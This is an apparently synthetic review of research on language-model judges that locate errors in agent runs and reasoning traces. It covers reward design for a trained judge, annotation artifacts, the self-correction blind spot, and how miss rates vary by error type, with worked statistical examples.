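The TRAVERSE team also trained their own judge, Scout, from a Qwen3 reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. The training labels marked which steps were wrong but gave no reasons. The team therefore showed Gemini 3 Flash the labels and had it write an analysis of every step, trying again until its verdicts matched the labels. Scout first learned to imitate these analyses on 1,904 software and computer-use runs. It then wrote its own, and reinforcement learning with GRPO rewarded the better ones:

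reward = 0.7 × step score + 0.3 if the verdict on the whole run is right

On a failed run, the step score is the share of correct steps that Scout accepts multiplied by the share of wrong steps that it flags. On a correct run, the score is 1 if Scout accepts every step and 0 otherwise. About 91% of the steps in the training data are correct, but Scout scores 0 if it accepts every step of a failed run. Averaging the two shares instead would give it 0.5.

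The reward gives no extra weight to the first mistake. Suppose a failed run has 20 correct steps and 5 wrong ones, and Scout accepts the correct steps and flags every wrong one except the first. Its step score is 0.8 and its reward is 0.86.

The team nevertheless reports that Scout locates failures far better than the frontier judges. The main test used 258 runs that were not in the training data, of which 133 had failed. The team also reports that the ability transferred to science, which was left out of the training. The evidence for that transfer is thin, because TRAVERSE has only 38 failed science runs, so each one changes the score by 2.6 points.

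Scout can also choose among several attempts at a task by estimating how likely each is to be correct. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five attempts at each of 89 tasks, the attempts Scout chose solved 90.2% of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices from the same attempts solved 84.3%, about five fewer tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 81.8% with a single attempt. On the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Scout reached 78.0% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 77.4%. Choosing an attempt requires only a judgement of the whole run, so these results don't show that Scout's error locations were useful.

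### Learning the annotators' definition

Some of Scout's lead may come from learning how the annotators decide where a mistake begins. The frontier judges had TRAVERSE's definition in the prompt but no labelled examples, whereas Scout was trained on nearly two thousand labelled runs.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) shows how much a labelling rule can matter. Most of the failures in the study came from customer-service agents that gave up, and the labels marked the point where they did. Mistral-Small-24B identified the labelled step in 41% of one set of airline runs and 5% of another. When given the rule, it reached 85% and 31%. But always naming the last step, without reading the run, would have scored 88% and 67%.

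Training on labels can also teach a model to rely on a cue unrelated to the error. In the text-game runs that Xu and Gao used, the planted error was almost always in the last step with any written reasoning, because of how the benchmark's creators inserted it. Two small Qwen models trained on the labels located at least 99.7% of the errors. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the smaller model's accuracy fell by about 98 points and the larger model's by 31 to 36. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by 4 and 9 points.

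TRAVERSE's mistakes arose naturally, so Scout can't have relied on this flaw. Scout's success in choosing among attempts also suggests that it learned more than the annotators' habits, because the benchmarks' own tests decided which attempts had succeeded. Researchers could measure the effect of those habits by giving the frontier judges labelled examples, or by having new annotators label the test runs from the written definition alone. If Scout's lead shrank much in either case, part of that lead would have come from familiarity with the annotators' habits.

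### Newer judges and the value of a label

Shen and colleagues gave TRAVERSE's software prompt to newer models in October 2026. The models read 47 failed runs and 10 successful ones by an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol named the same step, or both reported no mistake, in 52 of the 57 runs. GPT-5.5 and o3 did so in only 21. But the two newest models also reported a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5 and 3 for o3, so their agreement doesn't prove they were right.

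Instead of comparing the judges with human labels, Shen and colleagues measured where the agent's prospects got worse. They rebuilt the state of the computer at many points in each failed run and let the agent continue from there several times. The loss at a step is

drop = chance of success before the step − chance of success after it

In the matplotlib run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before step 6 and in none of 32 from just after it. Three of the four judges named step 17 as the first mistake, and the fourth, o3, named step 49, a test run that passed. Across all the runs, the judges named 95 different steps. The chance of success did not fall at 64 of these, and it fell by 0.2 or more at only 4.

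These results don't mean that two thirds of the labels were wrong. With as few as 16 continuations on each side of a step, chance can easily hide a small drop. The size of the drop also depends on how often the agent makes the mistake. Suppose an agent would solve a task 80% of the time if it avoided a certain wrong diagnosis, but avoids it in only one run out of ten. Even if the diagnosis always led to failure, adopting it would lower the agent's chance of success only from 8% to zero.

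Many failures also have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 failed runs, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, and in simulated repeats the researchers' own procedure found the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. A human annotator did little better than the models, since the researchers tested 10 human labels and the chance of success did not fall at 5 of them.

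Other experiments support the same conclusion. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found an action that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them. *DoVer* (2025), which tests explanations of a failure by changing the run and continuing it, found that several different changes could each make the same task succeed. A judge can therefore miss the labelled step and still identify a place where a different action would have made the run succeed.

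## Models checking their own work, and finding errors compared with repairing them

An agent that works alone has to notice its own mistakes and then fix them. Most benchmarks test neither skill directly, because they give a checker traces that other models wrote and score only whether it finds the error.

### Reading one's own traces

He and colleagues compared how well three reasoning models judged their own DeltaBench traces and those of the other models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview all scored lower on their own. R1 had the largest gap, with a score 36% lower. (This must be a relative drop, since R1's macro-F1 on the whole benchmark was only 28.4.)

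The comparison is confounded because different models make different errors. Calculation errors, which were the easiest for most checkers to recognise, made up 17.9% of QwQ's errors but only 3.1% of R1's. R1's own traces therefore contained few easy errors, and another checker might have done just as badly on those traces.

Trace difficulty can't explain the whole pattern, though. If only difficulty mattered, at least one of the three models would have written easier traces than the other two did on average, and would have scored at least as high on its own traces as on theirs. But all three scored lower on their own traces. The gaps for Gemini and QwQ were smaller than R1's, so chance may have contributed.

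Hard2Verify gives a better comparison because three models each checked the proofs of all three. The table shows how they labelled individual steps.

| Checker | Faulty steps caught in Claude's proofs (%) | In Gemini's (%) | In GPT-5's (%) | Correct steps accepted in Claude's proofs (%) | In Gemini's (%) | In GPT-5's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.8 | 24.9 | 25.1 | 95.9 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
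| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 74.6 | 78.4 | 87.6 | 92.9 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 74.0 | 79.4 | 94.3 | 92.1 | 96.2 |

Gemini caught 74.6% of the faulty steps in its own proofs and 80.5% of those in Claude's. Pandit and colleagues relate this to earlier evidence that models have trouble correcting their own mistakes. But GPT-5 caught only 74.0% of the faulty steps in Gemini's proofs, one step fewer than Gemini did, so Gemini's errors were harder to find. The two checkers were also within one percentage point of each other on GPT-5's proofs, so neither was noticeably worse at catching errors because they were its own.

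Claude caught far more errors in its own proofs than in those of the other two models, probably because it was the weakest author and its mistakes were the easiest to catch. Noticing one mistake also helped more in Claude's proofs, because every step that builds on an error is also labeled faulty, and Claude's proofs average between five and six faulty steps, compared with about three for the other two models.

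Authorship had a larger effect on false alarms. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but 85.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepted more of its own correct steps than of Gemini's. A model may accept an argument more readily if it would have made the same one.

### The self-correction blind spot

In both of these tests, a model reads its own work as if someone else had submitted it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested what happens when the error is in the reply that the model is still writing. He placed the same wrong statement, such as a claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and let the model continue. He then calculated

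blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message and 20% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%.

Tsui used trivial questions, GSM8K solutions with planted errors, and PRM800K solutions with natural errors by other models. Across 14 open chat models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The models could correct many of these errors, since they did so when the errors came from a user.

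Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. The table compares two Llama models distilled from R1 with a related chat model.

| Distilled model | Source of the errors | Accuracy, error in user's message (%) | Accuracy, error in own reply (%) | Blind spot (%) | Blind spot of the chat model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Trivial questions | 90.6 | 46.2 | 49 | 83 |
| 8 billion parameters | GSM8K | 69.2 | 59.9 | 13 | 97 |
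| 8 billion parameters | PRM800K | 49.1 | 48.9 | under 1 | 89 |
| 70 billion parameters | Trivial questions | 95.8 | 85.0 | 11 | 46 |
| 70 billion parameters | GSM8K | 88.9 | 91.6 | −3 | 69 |
| 70 billion parameters | PRM800K | 62.5 | 65.6 | −5 | 32 |

A model can have a small blind spot and still correct errors poorly. The smaller model has almost no blind spot on PRM800K, but it recovers from fewer than half of the errors in either position.

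Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In several common datasets for training chat models, at least half of the examples contain no word that signals a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one dataset and 170 in the other. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though almost none of those traces were mathematical.

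Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without training. It raised the accuracy of the chat model DeepSeek-V3-0324 from 56.7% to 90.2%, about the same as R1-0528's 90.8%. But every reply in the test contained an error, so asking the model to look again could hardly do harm. In 2023 experiments by Huang and colleagues, asking GPT-4 to review its answers lowered its accuracy.

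The design also can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears. A user's message gives the model a new turn in which to respond, while its own reply may already look finished. The effect is much harder to see with natural errors. When Tsui showed models errors that they had made and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, even when he presented the errors as someone else's. He treats this as a lower bound on the errors that models could have caught, because a model may miss the rest for lack of knowledge. The 64.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use.

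*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) accepts this result and looks for a formal explanation of why writing a token would make an error in it harder to detect. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports more mixed results, with models detecting their own errors on objective tasks but doing so poorly on subjective ones.

The blind spot can't account for R1's lower score on its own DeltaBench traces, because R1 read those as outside text.

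### Reflection within a trace

Reasoning models often reconsider what they have written, but in DeltaBench this seldom helped. He et al. describe about 67.8% of reflections as useless, meaning they did not lead to the right answer. Their breakdown suggests, however, that the figure may be the share of traces without a useful reflection. R1 had the highest proportion of useful reflections, and all three models did better in mathematics than in other subjects.

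Whether a reflection leads to the right answer is a poor measure of error finding, since a model may correctly find and fix one error and then fail because of another.

### Giving a model the true location

To measure whether finding errors still lags behind repairing them, researchers would take a reasoning model's own faulty traces and have it try again under three conditions:

1. The model learns that its answer is wrong, looks for the first error itself and continues from just before it.
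2. The researchers supply the true location, and the model continues from there.
3. The model continues from a random step.

The difference between the first two success rates measures how much the model loses by having to find the error itself. If the difference is near zero, finding the error no longer limits repair. The third condition tests whether the location matters at all, because a model that can't solve the problem from any point would also show no difference. Tyen and colleagues compared true and random locations for PaLM 2 in 2023.

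Several studies from 2026 come close to this experiment. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* told five models whether their first answers were right, but not where any error was. This raised accuracy over unaided reflection by 7.4 points for GPT-4o but only 1.1 for R1. R1 may already have recognised most of the wrong answers it could fix. Part of the gain comes from models keeping right answers they would otherwise have changed.

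In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, models including the reasoning models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b wrote one thought at a time. When an answer key showed that their answer was wrong, they located the error themselves. Accuracy rose by 20% to 40%, and stronger models located their errors more precisely. Some of that gain comes from repeated attempts, since the process stopped as soon as an attempt matched the answer key.

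According to the same study, it is unsurprising that models can repair an error when they know where it is, because continuing from a correct beginning takes the same ability as solving the problem. If so, a model's repair rate should rise as it gets better at solving problems, and the gap will close only if its ability to locate errors improves faster.

*MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did tell models where the error was, though the errors were planted. It gave models 200 questions about images, each with a short chain of reasoning into which GPT-5 had inserted one error. The table shows how often the models then answered correctly.

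| Model | Question only (%) | With the faulty reasoning (%) | Type of error also given (%) | Faulty step marked instead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 82.5 | 90.5 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 80.5 | 89.5 | 82.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 80.5 | 81.5 | 88.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct (chat) | 78.5 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 82.5 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick (chat) | 73.0 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 75.5 |

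Marking the faulty step added 1.5 points for Gemini and GPT-5.2, or three questions out of 200. The small gain is consistent with these models already being able to find the error, but it is weak evidence for it, because they could answer about 80% of the questions without the faulty reasoning, which left little room for improvement. The chains also average only 95 words, so there was little to search. As with critics rewarded for successful revision, a right answer doesn't show that the model used the information it received.

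Naming the type of error helped the strongest models much more, adding 8 to 9 points. The four types were misreading the image, misunderstanding the question, using wrong knowledge and reasoning badly. Labeling an error as a misreading, for example, directs the model back to the image, whereas a step number only locates the mistake in the text.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used natural errors by reasoning models. Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond and 100 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-6 Astra then marked the errors in the failed traces. When the original models continued from just before a marked error, they reached the right answer in 5.9% of 2,478 cases. When the researchers also supplied a corrected step, the figure rose to 9.7%. (Both percentages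 are calculated from the published counts.)

Knowing an error's location was therefore far from enough to rescue these traces. The rates were also low for two other reasons. GPT-6 Astra marked about 4.5 errors per failed trace on average, so a model that continued from a later error still had the earlier ones in its text. The models had also already failed these questions.

The correction helped most where a model could complete the remaining steps. For errors that the models tended to repeat when asked about that step alone, correcting the step raised the number of right answers from 8 to 23 out of 63 on GPQA-Diamond, but only from 16 to 20 out of 326 on Humanity's Last Exam. The models never had to find the errors themselves in this experiment, so it doesn't show how searching for them would have affected the results.

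### An audit of GPT-6 Astra's locations and repairs

Li and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra write a minimal correction for each error it marked, without seeing the reference answer. GPT-6.1 Sol then checked a random sample of 48 of the 3,197 marked errors, 12 for each combination of model and question set. It confirmed 42 of the 48 locations (87.5%) and 33 of the 42 corrections at those locations (78.6%).

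These figures suggest that the gap may have reversed, with a strong reasoning model now better at finding errors than at repairing them, but the sample is too small to establish this. The apparent reversal comes from one group of about a dozen cases, Qwen's traces on GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-6.1 Sol confirmed 11 of 12 locations but only 6 of 11 corrections. In the other three groups combined, it confirmed 31 of 36 locations (86%) and 27 of 31 corrections (87%).

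The judge also comes from the same company as the model it judged, and the two may make the same mistakes. When Shen and colleagues gave both models a set of agent runs, the two usually agreed, even though both reported mistakes in most of the successful runs. An incorrect location could pass the audit if both models misunderstood the same step.

The 87.5% also measures something different from the 2023 location scores. It is the share of the errors GPT-6 Astra marked that were real, so it doesn't show how many real errors GPT-6 Astra missed. If a trace contained ten errors and a checker marked five steps, four of them correctly, an audit like this one would confirm 80% of the marked locations even though the checker found only 40% of the errors. GPT-6 Astra searched only failed traces, so the audit also doesn't show how often the model would report errors in correct ones.

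The standard for a repair also differed. Tyen and colleagues counted a repair as successful if the model reached the right answer, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol judged only whether the replacement step was accurate. A direct comparison would need traces in which people had already marked every error. GPT-6 Astra would continue each trace twice, once from the error location it chose and once from the true one.

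## Which errors are still missed

GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort accepted 112 invalid proofs on *AdvancedMathBench*, and the smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251. For both models, nearly 90% of these proofs contained reasoning errors or structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. The researchers conclude that models now have trouble detecting flaws that a checker can find only by considering the argument as a whole.

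A common explanation for the remaining misses is that models catch plain errors and overlook subtle ones. The 90% figure is not enough to establish this, because if 90% of all the invalid proofs had errors of these two types, the models would be no worse at catching them than any others. The category of reasoning errors is also broad and includes both computational mistakes and unjustified leaps.

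### What would show that misses are concentrated

A proper test needs the same checker's miss rate for each type of error, meaning the share of those errors it fails to catch. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Type of error | Errors | Missed | Share of all misses (%) | Miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty inference | 700 | 210 | 70 | 30 |
| Calculation slip | 200 | 40 | 13 | 20 |
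| Missing case | 100 | 50 | 17 | 50 |

Faulty inferences account for 70% of the misses, but they also account for 70% of the errors, and the checker misses them at the average rate of 30%. Missing cases supply few of the misses but are much harder to catch. In general,

share of misses / share of errors = miss rate for the type / overall miss rate

and misses are concentrated in a type if this ratio is well above 1. For missing cases it is 1.67.

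Real sets of errors can be just as unbalanced. Logical errors make up about 65% of the errors in *LSR-Ben*, and more than 90% in three of its nine subjects. Even if a checker were equally good at catching every type, most of the errors it missed would be logical.

Comparing miss rates between error types also requires errors from problems of similar difficulty. Suppose a checker misses 20% of the errors in easy problems and 60% in hard ones, whatever their type. If 80% of calculation slips occur in easy problems and 80% of missing cases occur in hard ones, the checker will miss 28% of the calculation slips and 52% of the missing cases. *ProJudge* (2025), a test that covers several scientific subjects, found more varied errors in harder problems and more reasoning errors in later steps. The difficulty of the problem and the position of the error in the solution can therefore both look like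 an effect of type.

### What "subtle" can mean

An error can be hard to notice for several unrelated reasons:

- A calculation slip, such as 17 × 24 = 398, changes very little on the page, but a checker only has to redo the multiplication.
- A solver can carry out a wrong strategy without any slips. Always driving to the nearest unvisited town gives a valid route, but not necessarily the shortest one.
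- A missing case may leave no false statement to object to. The checker has to work out which cases should be there.
- An unproved generalisation can hold in every example that the checker tries. The expression *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number from 1 to 39, but for *n* = 40 it equals 41².
- The effect of an error may appear only later. A solver who misreads a condition can write ten lines of sound algebra before arriving at 7.5 passengers.

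### Scores by type of error

He et al. sorted the errors in DeltaBench into 23 types and compared checkers on the five most common. Most checkers did best on calculation errors and worst on strategy errors, where the model being checked had chosen an unsuitable approach. DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors.

This fits the claim about subtle errors, but F1 depends on false alarms as well as missed errors. A false alarm has no error type, because the flagged section is sound, and He et al. don't explain how they assigned false alarms to types. A checker that flags 30% of faulty sections and 10% of sound ones misses 70% of the errors no matter how many sections are faulty. But its F1 is 39% when 300 of 1,000 sections are faulty and 27% when 100 are, a difference about as large as the one between DeepSeek-V3's scores.

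The comparison also mixes traces from different subjects and models. Calculation errors were among the most common types in mathematics but not in the other subjects, and they were much more frequent in QwQ's traces than in R1's. A checker's score on calculation errors therefore partly measures how well it checks QwQ's mathematics.

*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a proper test, although it uses planted errors. GPT-4o inserted 20 types of error into correct solutions, with about 150 traces for most types. The problems for each type came from the same four sources, so difficulty should be similar across types. Average length is also similar, at 8.5 to 8.7 steps, except in traces with an error in a checking step, which average 10.8.

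The table groups errors by the kind of step that contains them. The scores are averages calculated from the published results for each type. They use the same formula as PRMBench, which gives about 50 for guessing.

| What the faulty step does | Average position of first error | GPT-4o (chat) | o3-mini (reasoning) | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (PRM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 1.5 | 61 | 65 | 60 |
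| Divides it into parts | 3.0 | 65 | 65 | 57 |
| Gathers relevant facts | 3.1 | 66 | 67 | 59 |
| Draws a conclusion | 5.4 | 68 | 79 | 71 |
| Checks earlier steps | 6.9 | 75 | 75 | 66 |
| Combines results | 7.2 | 74 | 81 | 79 |

All three models were worse at catching errors in how a solution set up the problem than errors in its conclusions. o3-mini rejected 69.0% of all faulty steps and GPT-4o rejected 57.5%, while both accepted about 83% of the correct ones. o3-mini's lead over GPT-4o was about 10 points on faulty conclusions but 4 points or less on the three kinds of set-up error. A checker can test a conclusion by deriving it again, but may find nothing to derive in a bad plan.

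This is fairly good evidence that some types of error are harder to locate, but it doesn't separate the effect of an error's type from the effect of its position. Set-up errors come early, so more of the later steps depend on them. Traces with an error in restating the problem have 4.2 faulty steps on average, compared with 2.0 for traces with an error in combining results. A checker that accepts steps because they follow validly from an early error can lose credit for several steps at once.

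Models often scored lowest on redundant steps, as some did on PRMBench. o3-mini scored only 53.0 when a step gathered irrelevant facts. Since redundancy isn't really an error, these low scores don't show that a model misses subtle errors.

### Two gaps in Olympiad proofs

Pandit and colleagues describe two flaws in Hard2Verify proofs that the reasoning model Seed-OSS-36B accepted. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an equality that held at a single point but matched coefficients as if the two sides were the same polynomial. This is invalid because two different polynomials can be equal at one point. For example, 2*x* + 1 and *x* + 3 both equal 5 at *x* = 2. The annotators rejected the step for this reason, but Seed-OSS approved it without mentioning that it generalised from a single point.

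The other proof, by Claude Sonnet 4, is for a problem from the 2024 IMO shortlist. The task is to find all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊*n*α⌋ is a multiple of *n* for every positive integer *n*, where ⌊*x*⌋ means *x* rounded down. The answer is the even integers, so the proof has to rule out every other number. Claude wrote α as *m* + β, where *m* is an integer and β is the fraction left over, and considered only odd *m* with β of at least 2/3. The annotators pointed out that this ignores even *m* with β between 0 and 1/3.

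Claude's argument doesn't cover α = 2.2. That value does fail the condition, because 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 11 = 31, which isn't a multiple of 5. A checker that tests the conclusion on particular numbers will therefore always find it true. To notice the gap, the checker has to list the possible values of α and compare them with the cases in the proof.

Both flaws are subtle, but they don't show that Seed-OSS misses mainly subtle errors. It missed 63% of all the faulty steps in Hard2Verify, so examples of many kinds are easy to find. Pandit and colleagues give no scores by error type, and they treat both cases as part of a general tendency to accept unjustified claims.

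### Errors that become visible later

A checker may notice that something is wrong but pick a step after the first error. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* gives the example of a ten-year-old boy with newly developed diabetes who needs daily insulin. Step 2 settles on a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 make plausible points about genes and immune cells. Step 5 then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. GoV, a method that judges each step using only what comes before it, picked step 5, but the error is labeled at step 2.

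The researchers' own method, PRO, also compares each step with the one that follows. It works by prompting a language model, without further training:

1. The model judges whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether the next step can build on it.
2. If a step follows from the earlier ones but can't support the next, the model divides the two steps into smaller pieces and checks again.
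3. The first problem that remains marks where the error becomes visible. The model then proposes up to five steps where it may have started.
4. The model rewrites each of these steps, checks whether the inconsistency disappears, and chooses the most likely origin.

The table gives balanced F1, calculated from the published accuracies. The school problems are the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, which has natural errors. The medical set has 450 traces, half of them with a planted error.

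| Model | School problems, GoV | School problems, PRO | Medicine, GoV | Medicine, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79 | 79 | 41 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82 | 83 | 43 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87 | 87 | 43 | 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79 | 80 | 22 | 41 |

PRO gained about 10 points on average in medicine but less than one on the school problems. In medicine, it located 8 to 15 percentage points more of the errors than GoV but accepted 2 to 11 points fewer of the correct traces. Either delayed effects cause few misses in short school problems, or PRO doesn't help with those misses. The researchers don't count how often an error starts in one step and becomes visible in a later one, so the share of misses that arises this way is unknown.

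Comparing a step with its successor also isn't enough by itself. With Qwen2.5-32B, PRO located only 44.9% of the errors in school problems without the final choice among candidates, while a version without any of the three additions to forward checking located 56.3%.

Li and colleagues report a similar delay on Socratic-PRMBench, where o3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B tended to flag later steps than the labels did, whereas the PRM Math-Shepherd flagged too many early steps. They conclude that o3-mini and the Qwen PRM are slow to detect errors. But they compared the overall distributions of flagged and labelled positions, not the two positions within each trace. A checker that missed many early set-up errors completely and located all the others exactly would show the same shift. GPT-5.5's near misses on TRAVERSE's agent runs are also ambiguous, because a nearby step may not be a consequence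 of the mistake.

### Length and a tendency to accept

Length can cause misses even when the type of error stays the same. The PRO experiments also included an arithmetic task, Number Triangle Summation, which varied in depth while the rate of planted errors stayed at 50%. With Llama-3.3-70B, GoV's score fell from 99.4 at the smallest size to 46.6 at the largest, and PRO's fell from 98.4 to 56.5. The task uses the same kind of arithmetic at every size, so subtler errors probably don't explain the drop. Harder problems in DeltaBench tend to produce longer traces, so length may account for some of the difference between error types there.

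A lenient checker also misses errors of every type, including the subtle ones. Many weak checkers are lenient on Hard2Verify, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found false alarms more often than missed errors. False alarms were the most common mistake in one of its tests, and DeepSeek-V3 rejected every correct proof. However, that test has 247 correct proofs and only 53 faulty ones, so false alarms had many more chances to occur. DeepSeek-Reasoner still accepted 28 of the faulty proofs and o4-mini accepted about 40% of them, while Gemini 3.1 accepted none and seldom named the wrong location.

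### How far disputed labels limit scores

Some apparent misses are disagreements with the annotators. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a physics solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step. Allowing a difference of one step raised agreement to 64.3%.

A simple model turns these figures into a rough ceiling. If each annotator independently names the true step with probability *p*, and mistaken annotators rarely choose the same wrong step, two annotators agree about *p*² of the time. Then

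*p* ≈ √0.434 ≈ 0.66

and a checker that always found the true step would match one annotator's label only about 66% of the time. Applying similar reasoning to the verdicts gives about 92% on correct solutions, so the perfect checker's balanced F1 would be about 77.

The pilot was small, and the researchers later simplified the annotation, so the true ceiling on scores could be quite different. The ceiling also rises when several people label each trace and researchers discard the disputed ones, which is how scores on ProcessBench can reach about 86. Disagreement among annotators can't explain every low score, since the judges did badly on TRAVERSE even though its annotators agreed fairly well.

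Label noise can also make misses look concentrated in certain error types when they aren't. If the labels are right for 95% of calculation slips and 70% of unjustified inferences, a perfect checker will appear to miss 5% of the slips and 30% of the inferences. Annotators probably disagree more about whether a proof gives enough detail than about whether a multiplication is correct.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) shows how such a dispute can arise. An agent found the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of 11 valid ones. The three it rejected relied on unstated conventions. One divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem described only as positive semi-definite, which allows those entries to be zero. The experts had assumed they were positive, as is usual in that field. The agent's objection was correct by the stated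 definition but counted as a mistake.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* examines 17 cases in which GPT-5.4 disagreed with the paper's automatic checker. The researchers sided with GPT-5.4 in 13, and in 10 of those the checker had accepted a solution that omitted an important step. This supports GPT-5.4 over the checker, but doesn't test it against expert labels. The expert review by Wu and colleagues has the same limit, because the solutions their critic flagged had passed only an answer check. A stronger audit would take cases where a model disagrees with human step labels and have new experts judge both without knowing which came from the model.

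### Comparisons for models of 2026

A few studies compare types of error for recent models, and their results differ on which types are hard to detect. GPT-5.5 with thinking off was weak at detecting simple miscalculations in LSR-Ben, whereas the models in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* detected circular reasoning more easily than omitted parts of an argument.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) also found that explicit errors were easier for models to detect. Models compared mathematical problems in ordinary language with their translations into Lean, a language for formal proofs. They detected clear discrepancies, such as mismatched definitions, far more reliably than translations that failed to preserve the intended meaning. They also raised many false alarms. However, the test has no reasoning traces, and the prompt specified which category of error to look for.

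None of these studies combines natural errors, long traces and problems of matched difficulty. Hard2Verify could supply part of the missing comparison, because its annotators were instructed to document every error. Researchers could sort the first errors in its 158 faulty proofs by type and count how many of each type a current model misses. But some types might have few errors, and with only 15, a miss rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.
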